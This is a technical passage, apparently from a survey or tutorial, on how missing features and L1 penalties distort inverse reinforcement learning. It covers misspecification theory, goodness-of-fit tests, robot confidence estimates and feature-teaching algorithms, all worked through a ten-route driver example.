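| Reason for the zero | Example | Unpenalised refit that includes the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The driver doesn't care about speed, and the list includes keeping clear | Near zero, with a small standard error |
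| Inattention | The driver cares about speed but wasn't thinking about it on these trips | Near zero, with a small standard error |
| No variation | None of the ten routes has a toll | No unique value |
| A gap within the tolerance | The driver mildly dislikes slow routes, and λ is above 0.055 | About −0.5 |
| A correlated feature chosen instead | The scale for keeping clear is so small that the penalty keeps slowness | The true weight on keeping clear |
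| A missing feature that cancels the true weight | The driver's weight on slowness is −0.99, and the list omits keeping clear | Near zero, with a small standard error |

In demonstrations, inattention to a feature looks the same as indifference to it, because attention multiplies the feature's weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model a demonstrator's choices with the product βᵢθᵢ for each feature, where θᵢ is the true weight and βᵢ is the attention the demonstrator pays to the feature. If either factor is zero, the demonstrations are the same. People's comparisons between two options have the same problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if a person doesn't attend to the difference in reward, their answer gives no information about the sign or size of that difference.

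Sometimes no reward weight, zero or otherwise, fits the behaviour of a demonstrator with limited attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated road with parked cars, cones and patches of ice. The learner already knows the true reward and may add two bonuses of any size, one for driving over ice and one for driving over ice between cones. In one layout, no combination of these bonuses can capture the behaviour of a driver with limited attention. Even when a bonus improves the fit, it represents an oversight as a preference for ice.

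If no available route has a toll, every weight on tolls fits equally well, and any λ above zero selects a weight of exactly zero. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that more demonstrations in the same environment cannot supply the missing information, and has the learner choose environments that would. If some available routes do have tolls and the driver never takes them, the fitted weight on tolls is strongly negative, even though the recorded trips again contain no tolls.

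### The penalty picks one reward among many

Which weights are zero also depends on how the designer divides the world into features. Suppose a driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator cares only about staying on the road. One way to write this reward is +1 for each of the three lanes and 0 for each of the two off-road strips. Subtracting 1 from all five weights gives an equivalent reward, with 0 for each lane and −1 for each strip. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3 before the shift and 2 after it, so a weak L1 penalty selects the shifted version, and the driver appears to dislike leaving the road.

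If the designer splits each off-road strip into a near half and a far half, the positive version still has a penalty of 3, but the negative version has a penalty of 4. The same driver now appears to like each of the three lanes and to be indifferent to leaving the road. In general, the penalty shifts the weights of such a group until their median is zero, so a zero on the middle lane may mean only that the driver ranks it third of five. Changing a feature's units can also change which weights are zero, as with the scale for keeping clear.

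Skalse and Abate prove that a preference for simple rewards can't guarantee the right answer when the demonstrations don't determine it. Suppose two rewards produce identical demonstrations but make different routes best in another town. Any fixed rule for choosing among the rewards that fit will choose the same one whichever of the two is the true one, so the resulting route will be wrong in at least one case. This includes the rule of choosing the sparsest reward. The theorem assumes that the chosen reward fits the data exactly, so it applies to the L1 penalty in the limit as λ goes to zero. If the designer only needs a reward close to the true one, a rule that picks a reward midway between the candidates can do somewhat better, but its worst error is still at least half the distance between the two candidates that are furthest apart.

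A preference for sparsity helps when the true reward is sparse, because fewer candidates then fit the data. Skalse and Abate extend this to rewards that are only probably sparse, for which the conclusion also only probably holds. But the true reward has to be sparse in the features on the learner's list. The driver's reward for the ten routes has only one nonzero weight, and that weight belongs to a feature that isn't on the list.

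Data from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments if the training environments have linearly independent transition matrices, even when the data don't fully identify the reward. A penalty on the reward weights cannot guarantee this transfer.

### Confidence intervals computed after selection are too narrow

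If the weights that the L1 penalty leaves nonzero are refitted using the same trips that were used to select them, their standard errors will be too small, which can severely distort their confidence intervals.

A feature whose true weight is zero can still get a nonzero weight by chance. If the feature is unrelated to the others and λ equals two standard errors of its average, this happens in about 4.6% of samples, those in which its sample average differs from the model's by more than two standard errors. In those samples, the refitted weight is also about two standard errors or more from zero, so the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, always excludes the true value. With λ equal to one standard error, the feature gets a nonzero weight in 32% of samples, and the interval contains zero in 84% of those instead of 95%. Such errors are more likely when the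 list of candidate features is long. With 20 useless, independent features and λ at two standard errors, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets a nonzero weight.

Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2026), in *Inference for relative sparsity*, address this problem in a related setting. They look for treatment policies that improve on standard medical care while changing only a few of its coefficients, so that a doctor can see what is new. Their penalty is a weighted sum of |βₖ − bₖ|, where βₖ is a coefficient of the proposed policy and bₖ is its value in current practice. To get valid intervals, they split the patients into two independent groups. They use the first to select which coefficients should differ from current practice, and the second to estimate those coefficients and compute their intervals. The other coefficients stay at their current values instead of dropping to zero.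 They apply the method to hospital records on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

These are policy coefficients, but splitting the data also works for reward weights, though it makes the estimates less precise. With all 1,000 trips, the weight on keeping clear has a standard error of 0.098. If 500 trips are used to select the features, estimating the weight from the other 500 raises the standard error to 0.138.

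In the problem Weisenthal and colleagues studied, the policy that maximises reward always makes the same choice for a given patient, so its coefficients are infinite and have no interval. They therefore add a second penalty that keeps the new policy close to current practice, and estimate the coefficients of that constrained policy. The same problem arises in IRL when a reward is fitted to a driver who never makes a certain turn, and an interval around the penalised weight describes a quantity that depends on λ.

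The designer must also decide which of several equivalent versions of the reward the interval refers to. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops debiased estimates of reward coefficients under a stated normalisation, which selects one version. In the simulator, for example, fixing the middle lane's weight at zero would give the other four weights a definite meaning.

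Even a valid interval describes the best-fitting weight, not the driver's own weight. If slowness is the only feature and 500 fresh trips give the expected result, the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.18.

### Good predictions with the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning that accurate predictions do not show that the weights are even roughly right. Nobody observes a person's values directly. Fitting a model to actions improves its predictions of those actions, but it makes the inferred values more accurate only if the model needs more accurate values to predict better.

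Their main example is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small mistake about how the task leads to the goal may bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts better would then select the wrong values. The error becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that the person will ignore it.

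A penalty does little to change this. If boring work is the only feature and each day is a separate choice, the maximum entropy weight on boring work is log 99, or 4.60. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces it to 2.09, which still describes someone who loves boring work.

The same thing can happen on the ten routes. Suppose one learner's feature is whether a route is clear of pedestrians, which is what the driver cares about, but it relies on a poor map that marks three of the five clear routes and two of the five others. A second learner uses only slowness. In the first town, the best average log-likelihood per trip is −2.291 with the map and −2.194 with slowness, so slowness predicts better. If both are candidate features, slowness is also the first to get a nonzero weight as λ falls. In the second town, with an equally poor map, the map learner takes a clear route on 51.5% of trips and the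 slowness learner on 36.3%. If each always takes a route with the highest learned reward, the figures are 60% and 20%.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal should eventually predict better than its rivals, because it can also predict the details of how someone works. They call this reasonable but point to language modelling, where models that treated text as a simple sequence had predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical trees. The example shows that a more faithful model can predict less accurately, but not how often this happens in IRL.

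They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of procrastination, it assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does the task, the model fits the whole sequence with a high level of noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second model allows that she may give too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

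Alice's case calls for a better model of choice, but the case of Bob, a long-term smoker, is harder. He would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. A model in which he values smoking correctly predicts his choices in a wide range of hypothetical situations, so extra features and more varied demonstrations would not reveal the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL wouldn't find a person's true values even with unlimited data of this kind. Their argument relies on the judgement that Bob's choices differ from his values, and people base that judgement on experience with addiction rather than on the choices themselves.

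### How much error in the model of choice is too much

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's assumptions before the inferred reward becomes badly wrong. They focus mainly on the behavioural model, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, rather than the list of features.

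One measure of the distance between two rewards ranges from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. The calculation first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and overall size, and then compares what is left.

According to Skalse and Abate, the assumption that the demonstrator is exactly optimal tolerates no errors. If the goal is to rank all policies correctly, two noisy models, maximum causal entropy and the related Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, tolerate only a wrong assumption about how noisy the demonstrator is. If the goal is only to find the correct optimal policies, the Boltzmann model still works when the demonstrator follows any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the discount factor is slightly wrong,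 the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

They also prove that no continuous behavioural model is safe against small changes in the observed behaviour. The proof uses two opposite rewards that are both close to zero. In the ten-route example without any missing feature, a driver with a weight of +0.01 on slowness takes slow routes on 50.25% of trips, and a driver with −0.01 takes them on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point could therefore make one driver look like the other, even though their preferences are opposite. An L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero, so the signs of small surviving weights are unreliable. The result still holds if the designer excludes rewards below a certain size, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without making the preference any stronger.

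These theorems do not directly cover a missing feature. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines a model as robust to an error only if the model would predict the observed behaviour for some reward equivalent to the true one, so the behaviour must be possible under the model. The ten-route driver's behaviour is not possible under a model that lacks the pedestrian feature. Any weight on slowness gives all five slow routes the same probability, but the driver takes each clear slow route on 17.6% of trips and the slow route through pedestrians on 2.4%. The fit then returns the closest distribution the model can produce, and the theorems don't establish how far its weights are from the driver's.

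### Whether small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they first show that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

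Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action curves downwards in the reward parameters by at least a fixed amount c. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ̃ the ones the learner infers. Then, on average over datasets,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the KL divergence from the true behaviour to the behaviour the learner would predict with the true parameters, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Making the model of the demonstrator more accurate therefore tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

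Their experiments support this. In each one, the error in the inferred reward fell as the model of the demonstrator improved. In three gridworlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about immediate rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the power they needed or had not finished learning to fly. The researchers also collected landings from ten people, trained a policy to imitate them, and gradually moved the learner's assumptions from near-optimal flying towards that policy.

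Skalse and Abate criticise the work of Hong and colleagues on three points. It measures errors by the raw distance between rewards, which is a poor guide to behaviour. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. It also doesn't establish how often the curvature condition holds, though it gives a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. These objections limit the theorem more than the experiments, which show that some realistic biases do only moderate damage.

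None of the experiments had a missing feature. The unknown part of the reward was always a single number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad, and the learner's model always included that number. The ten-route example can test whether the result carries over to a missing feature. Suppose the designer treats the driver's wish to keep clear as an unexplained bias in someone whose true weight on slowness is zero. If weights may range from −1 to 1, the curvature condition holds with c = 0.106, and D is 0.328. The theorem then limits the squared error to 6.2. The actual squared error is 0.97, so the bound is correct. But it is uninformative, because no squared error in that range can exceed 4.

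The bound becomes useful when the missing feature has little influence on behaviour. If keeping clear is worth only 0.2 to the driver, D falls to 0.005 and the fitted weight on slowness falls to 0.12. To this extent the optimistic result carries over, because omitting a feature that barely affects the demonstrations causes little distortion in the other weights.

But the theorem measures errors only in the weights of listed features, and the most serious error may be a missing weight. A learner whose only feature is unrelated to keeping clear has zero error by this measure, even though it chooses routes at random.

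A feature can also have little influence on the data because it matters only in rare situations. Suppose pedestrians are out on one trip in a hundred, and on the other 99 the driver picks among the ten routes at random. D is then only 0.003, and the fitted weight on slowness is 0.009, which is almost exactly right. When pedestrians are out, the driver keeps clear of them 88.1% of the time, while the learner does so 50.1% of the time.

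## Testing whether the features are sufficient

A designer can often tell that a feature is missing without knowing what it is. The most direct test needs no new features and no fitted weights. Other tests compare environments, penalty strengths or how random the demonstrator appears, and each misses some cases.

### Trajectories with identical features

In a maximum entropy model, a trajectory's probability depends only on its features, so two trajectories with the same feature values are equally likely whatever the weights. In the ten-route example, five routes are fast and five are slow. With slowness as the only feature, the model predicts that each fast route makes up 20% of the fast trips and each slow route makes up 20% of the slow trips, whatever the weight on slowness. In the data, the one clear fast route makes up 65% of the fast trips, and the one slow route through pedestrians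 makes up 3% of the slow trips.

To allow for chance, the designer can compare the number of trips on each route with an equal split within its group, and add up (observed − expected)²/expected over all ten routes. If the features are sufficient, this sum exceeds 15.5 in about 5% of samples. For this driver it averages about 53 after 100 trips. With very few trips, an exact calculation is better. If a driver makes ten fast trips and the five fast routes are equally likely, the chance that at least one route is used six or more times is about 3%.

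*Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Distributions* (2020) mentions a test of this kind that Fisher derived for the Poisson distribution in 1950. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) describes the general result that, in models of exponential form, all data with the same feature totals are equally likely.

This result gives a test even when no two routes have the same features, if it is applied to several trips at once. Suppose three routes have zero, one and two left turns. One trip on the first route and one on the third have two turns in total, as do two trips on the second, so under the model P(0)·P(2) must equal P(1)². A driver who tolerates one turn but hates a second might take the three routes on 45%, 45% and 10% of trips, which gives 0.045 on the left and 0.203 on the right. The two sides differ because the driver's reward isn't proportional to the number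 of turns, even though that number is on the feature list.

An L1 penalty can't affect the equal-features test, because the test doesn't use the weights. The test can also check whether the penalty has dropped a feature that affects the driver's choices. For example, if the penalty drops slowness for the driver with weights of −0.5 on slowness and 2 on keeping clear, the five clear routes form one group. The fast one then makes up 29% of the group's trips instead of an equal share of 20%.

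The test cannot detect a missing feature that the listed features determine. If all five clear routes were slow and the other five fast, routes of the same speed would be equally common, and the fit would still give slowness a weight of 2. The test also needs trajectories with identical feature values, and a longer feature list leaves fewer of them. With continuous features, the designer has to group trajectories with similar values, and the groups must be narrow because, at a weight of 2, a difference of 0.1 in a feature already makes one trajectory 1.2 times as likely as another. The simple version of the test applies only when outcomes are deterministic, because luck also makes some trajectories more common when outcomes are random.

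The test can also miss problems that arise only in rare situations. If pedestrians are out on one trip in a hundred and the driver otherwise picks at random, the clear fast route makes up 20.2% of fast trips. That gap would reach two standard errors only after more than 200,000 trips.

### Checks across environments and penalty strengths

An unpenalised fit matches every feature average on the trips it was fitted to, so a good match there is no evidence that the list is complete. *ELEMENTAL* (2024), which uses a vision-language model to write feature code for robots, relies partly on this match. Its prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or discard a feature whose average differs greatly between the demonstrations and the learned behaviour, and a suggestion that a feature with a near-zero weight may be unimportant. Checking for mismatches is a sensible way to find coding errors and failed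 training, but it can fail to reveal a missing feature. The learner whose only feature is slowness, for example, has no mismatch. With an L1 penalty, a mismatch of λ is normal.

The match becomes informative in another environment. Using the weight of 0.99 from the first town, the learner predicts that 72.8% of trips in the second town will be slow, but the actual figure is 27.2%. After 100 trips, the gap is about ten standard errors.

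The designer can also fit the two towns separately and compare the weights. Slowness gets +0.99 in the first town and −0.99 in the second, and with 100 trips in each, the difference is about six standard errors. Pooling the trips would hide the problem. If each town supplies the same number, half of all trips are slow, so the fitted weight is zero and the pooled average matches perfectly.

Like any test on a held-out environment, this comparison can expose a proxy only if the proxy and the missing feature are related differently in the two towns. The weights can also change when no feature is missing. If the driver chooses less consistently in the second town, all the weights shrink by the same factor, so with several features the designer should compare the ratios between weights. Different priorities also change the ratios, which is a reason to compare the same driver in both towns.

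Another check is to follow each weight as λ falls. Suppose the list includes both features but records keeping clear as 0.5 instead of 1. Slowness is the first to get a nonzero weight, at λ = 0.228, and its weight grows to 0.22 at λ = 0.174, where keeping clear enters. The weight on slowness then falls to 0.13 at λ = 0.1 and to zero at λ = 0. A weight that rises and then falls, or changes sign, suggests that the feature was a proxy for another one on the list.

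This check can't detect when a listed feature is a proxy for something not on the list. When slowness is the only feature, its weight rises steadily to 0.99 as λ falls. The weight would follow the same path for a driver who really valued slowness at 0.99, because the fit uses only the share of trips that were slow.

### A joint belief over weights and confidence

Bobu and colleagues, in their work on people teaching a robot arm, use the apparent randomness of the demonstrator as a sign of missing features. They add a confidence parameter β to the maximum entropy model. Written with rewards instead of their costs, it is

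P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β θ·φ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The demonstrator picks trajectories at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best one when β is large. The learner keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), a probability for every combination of weights θ and confidence β. After a demonstration τ, it multiplies each probability by P(τ | θ, β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

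If some weighting explains the demonstration well, the belief concentrates on that weighting and a high β. If none does, a low β fits best for every weighting, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input. At β = 0, all weightings predict the same behaviour, so the demonstration doesn't change the belief about the weights.

Doubling θ and halving β gives the same probabilities, so β has no meaning unless the length of θ is fixed. Bobu and colleagues set the length of θ to 1. The ordinary weight vector is then w = βθ, and β is its length.

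They tried this on a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had three features: efficiency (measured by squared speed), distance from the table, and closeness to a laptop. To make the calculation feasible, they considered 19 directions for θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and replaced the sum over all trajectories with a sum over 1,500 sampled ones.

The belief responded differently to three demonstrations. After a computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the belief gave high probability to the correct weights and the highest available β. After a person's noisier demonstration of the same goal, it still favored the correct weights, but with a moderately high β and more spread. The third demonstration, the simulated one described earlier, kept the cup away from the person's body, and none of the features measured that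 distance. It led to the lowest values of β, even though it was optimal for its own goal and therefore less noisy than the second.

The researchers then collected demonstrations from 12 people in four situations.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high β for 10 of the 12 | Correct weights, β about 1 |
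| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every weighting | Even more weight on the lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β on avoiding the laptop for some people, low β for others | Low β, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear peak | Correct weights, fairly high β |

In the laptop task, the best single demonstration gave a β of 100. The value for the whole group was much lower because two people had come too close to the laptop. In the third situation, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the laptop feature became a proxy for distance from the body, and the robot's confidence was high even though its explanation was wrong. The table task had the opposite problem, because a single demonstration looked unreliable even though the relevant feature was on the list.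 That feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path lowered the cup to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually.

The ten-route example is another case where β doesn't clearly show that a feature is missing. A learner with the complete feature list finds β = 2, and a learner with only slowness finds β = 0.99. But a driver who truly valued slowness at 0.99 would also give β = 0.99. The equal-features test distinguishes the two drivers.

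Bobu and colleagues think that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a robot may explain the input fairly well with the wrong objective and mistake the remaining error for slight noise. The risk is greater with a rich feature set, because some weighting may fit almost any demonstration. If each of the ten routes had its own feature, the fit would be perfect. The shortest weight vector that achieves this would have +1 for each clear route and −1 for each of the others, so β would be √10, about 3.2. That is higher than with the correct list, although these weights provide no information about another town. The researchers propose using more, and more varied, data so that no single wrong objective can explain all of it.

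### Estimating confidence from a push

When a person corrects a moving robot, the robot observes only a push and has to respond almost immediately. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides which feature values the new trajectory should have and then chooses a small push that achieves them. All pushes that lead to the same feature values earn the same reward from the listed features, so the weights cancel, as in the equal-features test, and only effort distinguishes them.

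Let u be the person's push, u* the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values, c the cost of effort, and k the number of dimensions of the push. Approximating the model near u* gives

log P(u | β) ≈ −βc(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The difference in the denominator is the effort the person wasted, and halving it doubles β̂. Suppose the robot's only relevant feature is distance from the table. Pushing the arm straight down changes that distance efficiently, so β̂ is high. Twisting the arm to keep a cup upright may also change the distance slightly, but a much smaller push would have changed it as much, so β̂ is low.

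To calibrate this estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to make single corrections while the robot followed a fixed path without learning. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). When the robot lacked that feature, corrections still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as evidence about those features would have learned from them. The researchers used these data to convert β̂ into a probability that the robot's features explain a push, and the robot scales each weight update by a factor based on that probability.

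They then compared this method with a fixed β in a study with 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first saw the desired movement, so everyone was teaching the same objective.

When the relevant feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's movement significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001) and reduced how much its weights moved during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the methods (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted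 did not differ significantly. The method limits the damage from a push that the robot can't interpret, but it doesn't teach the robot what the push meant.

Later robots also respond to low confidence. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) has the robot start learning a new feature when the confidence β falls below a threshold. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses confidence to detect when a person steering a robot wants to do a task the robot doesn't know.

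### How an L1 penalty imitates low confidence

Since β is the length of the unrestricted weight vector, anything that shrinks the weights also lowers β. Suppose the learner has the complete list of features for the ten routes and sets λ by the sampling formula with η = 0.05. With 100 trips, λ is 0.148, and if the sample averages are exact, the penalised weight on keeping clear is 1.01. A designer who reads this weight as β would infer almost the same confidence as from an unpenalised fit without the pedestrian feature, which gives 0.99. With 10,000 trips, λ falls to 0.015 and the apparent β rises to 1.87, although the driver and the features are the same.

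Fixing θ at length 1 doesn't fully solve the problem if the penalty has already changed θ's direction. For the driver with weights of −0.5 and 2, the true length is 2.06, but if the penalty drops slowness and the designer refits only the other feature, β is 1.70.

The confidence test should therefore use an unpenalised refit with all the candidate features, including those the penalty dropped. This refit can overestimate β, because random errors in the weights lengthen the weight vector. With 20 irrelevant, uncorrelated features and a standard error of 0.1 for each weight, a completely random demonstrator would typically appear to have a β of about 0.45. The designer can avoid this by fitting the direction θ on half the trips and estimating β on the other half.

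Even then, β depends on the units of the features. If the designer records keeping clear as 0.5 instead of 1, its weight doubles and so does β, although the behaviour is the same. Bobu and colleagues likewise treat only relative values of β as meaningful, and suggest using a few simulated trajectories to set the threshold. A designer can do the same by simulating demonstrators who follow the listed features, then computing β with the same features, scaling and number of trips as in the real data.

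### Noise, inattention and features that don't transfer

When the feature list is complete, a low β may just mean that the demonstrator is noisy. The noise that the maximum entropy model assumes lowers β but never makes the equal-features test fail, because trajectories with the same features remain equally likely. Mixing drivers can have the same effect. If half the trips come from a driver with a weight of +1 on slowness and half from one with −1, the pooled β is zero and the data still pass the test, even though fitting each driver separately gives β = 1 for both.

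Inattention to a listed feature can also lower β. Merker and colleagues look for inattention by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A demonstrator who consistently pursues a feature tends to keep its value within a narrow range. They decide what counts as narrow by simulating policies that reward the feature and policies that ignore it. High variation may mean either inattention or indifference, so they first use a language model to remove features that look irrelevant to the task.

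This test covers only listed features, and a proxy can make its result misleading. The variance of slowness over the driver's trips is 0.198, compared with 0.25 for random choices, which weakly suggests that the driver attends to slowness, when in fact the driver ignores it. Errors in the diagnosis can also make the robot perform worse at first. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) discards what the demonstrations showed about any feature it classifies as poorly demonstrated, so a wrong classification loses useful information until the person's new answers replace it.

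A robot may also have the right feature in a form that doesn't transfer. Lourenço and colleagues consider a robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one position and then finds it in another. When a person pushes the arm away from the laptop and β̂ is low, the robot shifts both the original and the corrected trajectory back to the laptop's old position and recalculates β̂ for each feature. In their simulation, the shifted correction lowered the laptop feature's value from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero. The laptop feature therefore explained the push, and the robot only had to move that feature to the new position. If no feature explains the shifted correction, the robot concludes that one is missing. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time. It also doesn't show how to distinguish bad features from a wrong model of choice, a limit that Bobu and colleagues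 acknowledge for their own method.

### Wrong models of choice and unknown options

Sometimes the equal-features test fails because people treat similar options as a group. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same two paths and two more on the right, all with the same length, number of turns and colour. If the three right-hand paths were equally attractive, the usual softmax rule predicted that 23% of this second group would go left, but 41% did.

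The researchers' own model, which gives a path less weight when many others have similar features, predicted 47.5%. It still gives paths with identical features equal probability, so grouping makes the equal-features test fail only if people group paths by something that isn't on the feature list, such as which side of the obstacle a path takes.

Changing the available routes can distinguish grouping from a missing reward feature. Under the softmax rule, the odds between two routes depend only on their rewards, so adding a third route leaves those odds unchanged. The designer should therefore compare the odds between the same two routes before and after the change. The total for a group of routes isn't enough, because in the experiment the softmax rule could also produce the 41% if people found the two added paths less attractive and took each about 15% as often as the original right-hand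 path.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. The mistake is obvious if a person chooses an option the robot had assumed was unavailable, but otherwise the robot just learns the wrong reward.

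Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four gridworlds containing lava, with randomly chosen sets of options. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's true options. A negative value means the mistake helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
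| Yes | All of the person's options and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's options and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference. But in the last row, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set, and the robot then learns the opposite of the true reward. The largest regret in that row was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest it may be safer to assume too many options than too few, but assuming too many can also do harm. In another gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also rejected a path that avoided the lava. The regret was 0.666.

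Suppose a driver choosing among the ten routes has no preferences but doesn't know about the four fast routes through pedestrians. The driver picks the other six equally often, so 83% of trips are slow and the fitted weight on slowness is log 5, or 1.61. Every fast trip uses the clear route, so the equal-features test fails. The original driver, who knows all ten routes and prefers to keep clear of pedestrians, takes the four pedestrian routes on 9.5% of trips. The chance that this driver would avoid all four for 100 trips is less than 1 in 20,000.

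A designer who suspects that a driver doesn't know some routes can remove the routes that never appear and repeat the test. For the driver who doesn't know the four routes, the remaining six routes pass. For the original driver, the test still fails, because the slow route through pedestrians is far too rare. But if a driver never takes any of the five routes through pedestrians, not knowing about them and strongly disliking them explain the trips equally well. More trips of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations, so the designer has to show the driver the unused routes or ask about them.

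## Adding the missing features

A failed test shows that a feature is missing, but not which one. A person who knows what matters can name the feature or demonstrate it. Otherwise, an algorithm has to build the feature from sensor data, and if that data contains nothing about pedestrians, the algorithm can only build another proxy.

### Revealing features one at a time

TRGREEDY, an algorithm from Haug and colleagues, is meant for a teacher who already knows the true weight vector u and the learner's feature matrix A. Each time the teacher reveals a feature, A gains a row. For a human learner this could mean pointing out a quantity the learner had overlooked, and for a car it could mean installing a sensor. If the teacher could add any row at all, the obvious choice would be u itself, which amounts to stating the reward. Haug and colleagues therefore limit the teacher to a fixed list of teachable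 features. The teacher and the learner then repeat three steps:

1. For every feature left on the list, the teacher computes the teaching risk the learner would have after learning it.
2. The teacher reveals the feature that gives the lowest risk.
3. The learner trains a policy to match the teacher's feature expectations on its longer feature list.

A new row can only shrink ker A, the set of directions the learner can't see, so the teaching risk never rises.

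In the five-cell world, the learner starts with only the middle cell's feature and a teaching risk of 1. The teacher can reveal a feature for any other cell. Revealing an end cell lowers the risk to 0.77, while revealing a cell next to the middle lowers it only to 0.95, so TRGREEDY starts with an end cell. It then reveals the other end cell, which lowers the risk to 0.45, and needs two more rounds to reach zero. But if the teacher starts with the rightmost cell, the learner needs no further features. Only the best policy makes as many discounted visits to that cell, so a learner that matches that number of visits has to copy the policy exactly, even though its teaching risk is still 0.77.

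Haug and colleagues compared TRGREEDY with choosing the next feature at random and with PERFGREEDY, which simulates the learner's training with each remaining feature and picks the one that leads to the best performance. They ran 100 experiments in the same kind of 20 × 20 gridworld as before, with 70 randomly generated teachable features and γ = 0.9. TRGREEDY did significantly better than random selection. It did slightly worse than PERFGREEDY, but PERFGREEDY took far longer to run and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. In smaller gridworlds with a few very good cells and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually revealed the features of those cells first.

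TRGREEDY does not account for how directly a new feature represents what matters to the driver. Suppose the teacher of the slowness-only learner can reveal either keeping clear or a blend equal to slowness plus 0.1 for a clear route. Either one lowers the teaching risk from 1 to 0, so TRGREEDY ranks them equally. They are equally good without a penalty and with unlimited data. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, however, the learner keeps clear on only 60.3% of trips if it receives the blend, compared with 78.1% if it receives keeping clear and 57.7% if it receives neither. Expressing the driver's reward with the blend takes weights of +20 and −20, which the L1 term penalizes heavily.

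Computing the teaching risk requires both u and A, and few people know both. The designer is still trying to discover u. The driver may know what matters but probably doesn't know what the car can measure. TRGREEDY suits cases where an expert knows the reward and the learner's features but can't give the learner the reward directly.

### Teaching a feature by hand

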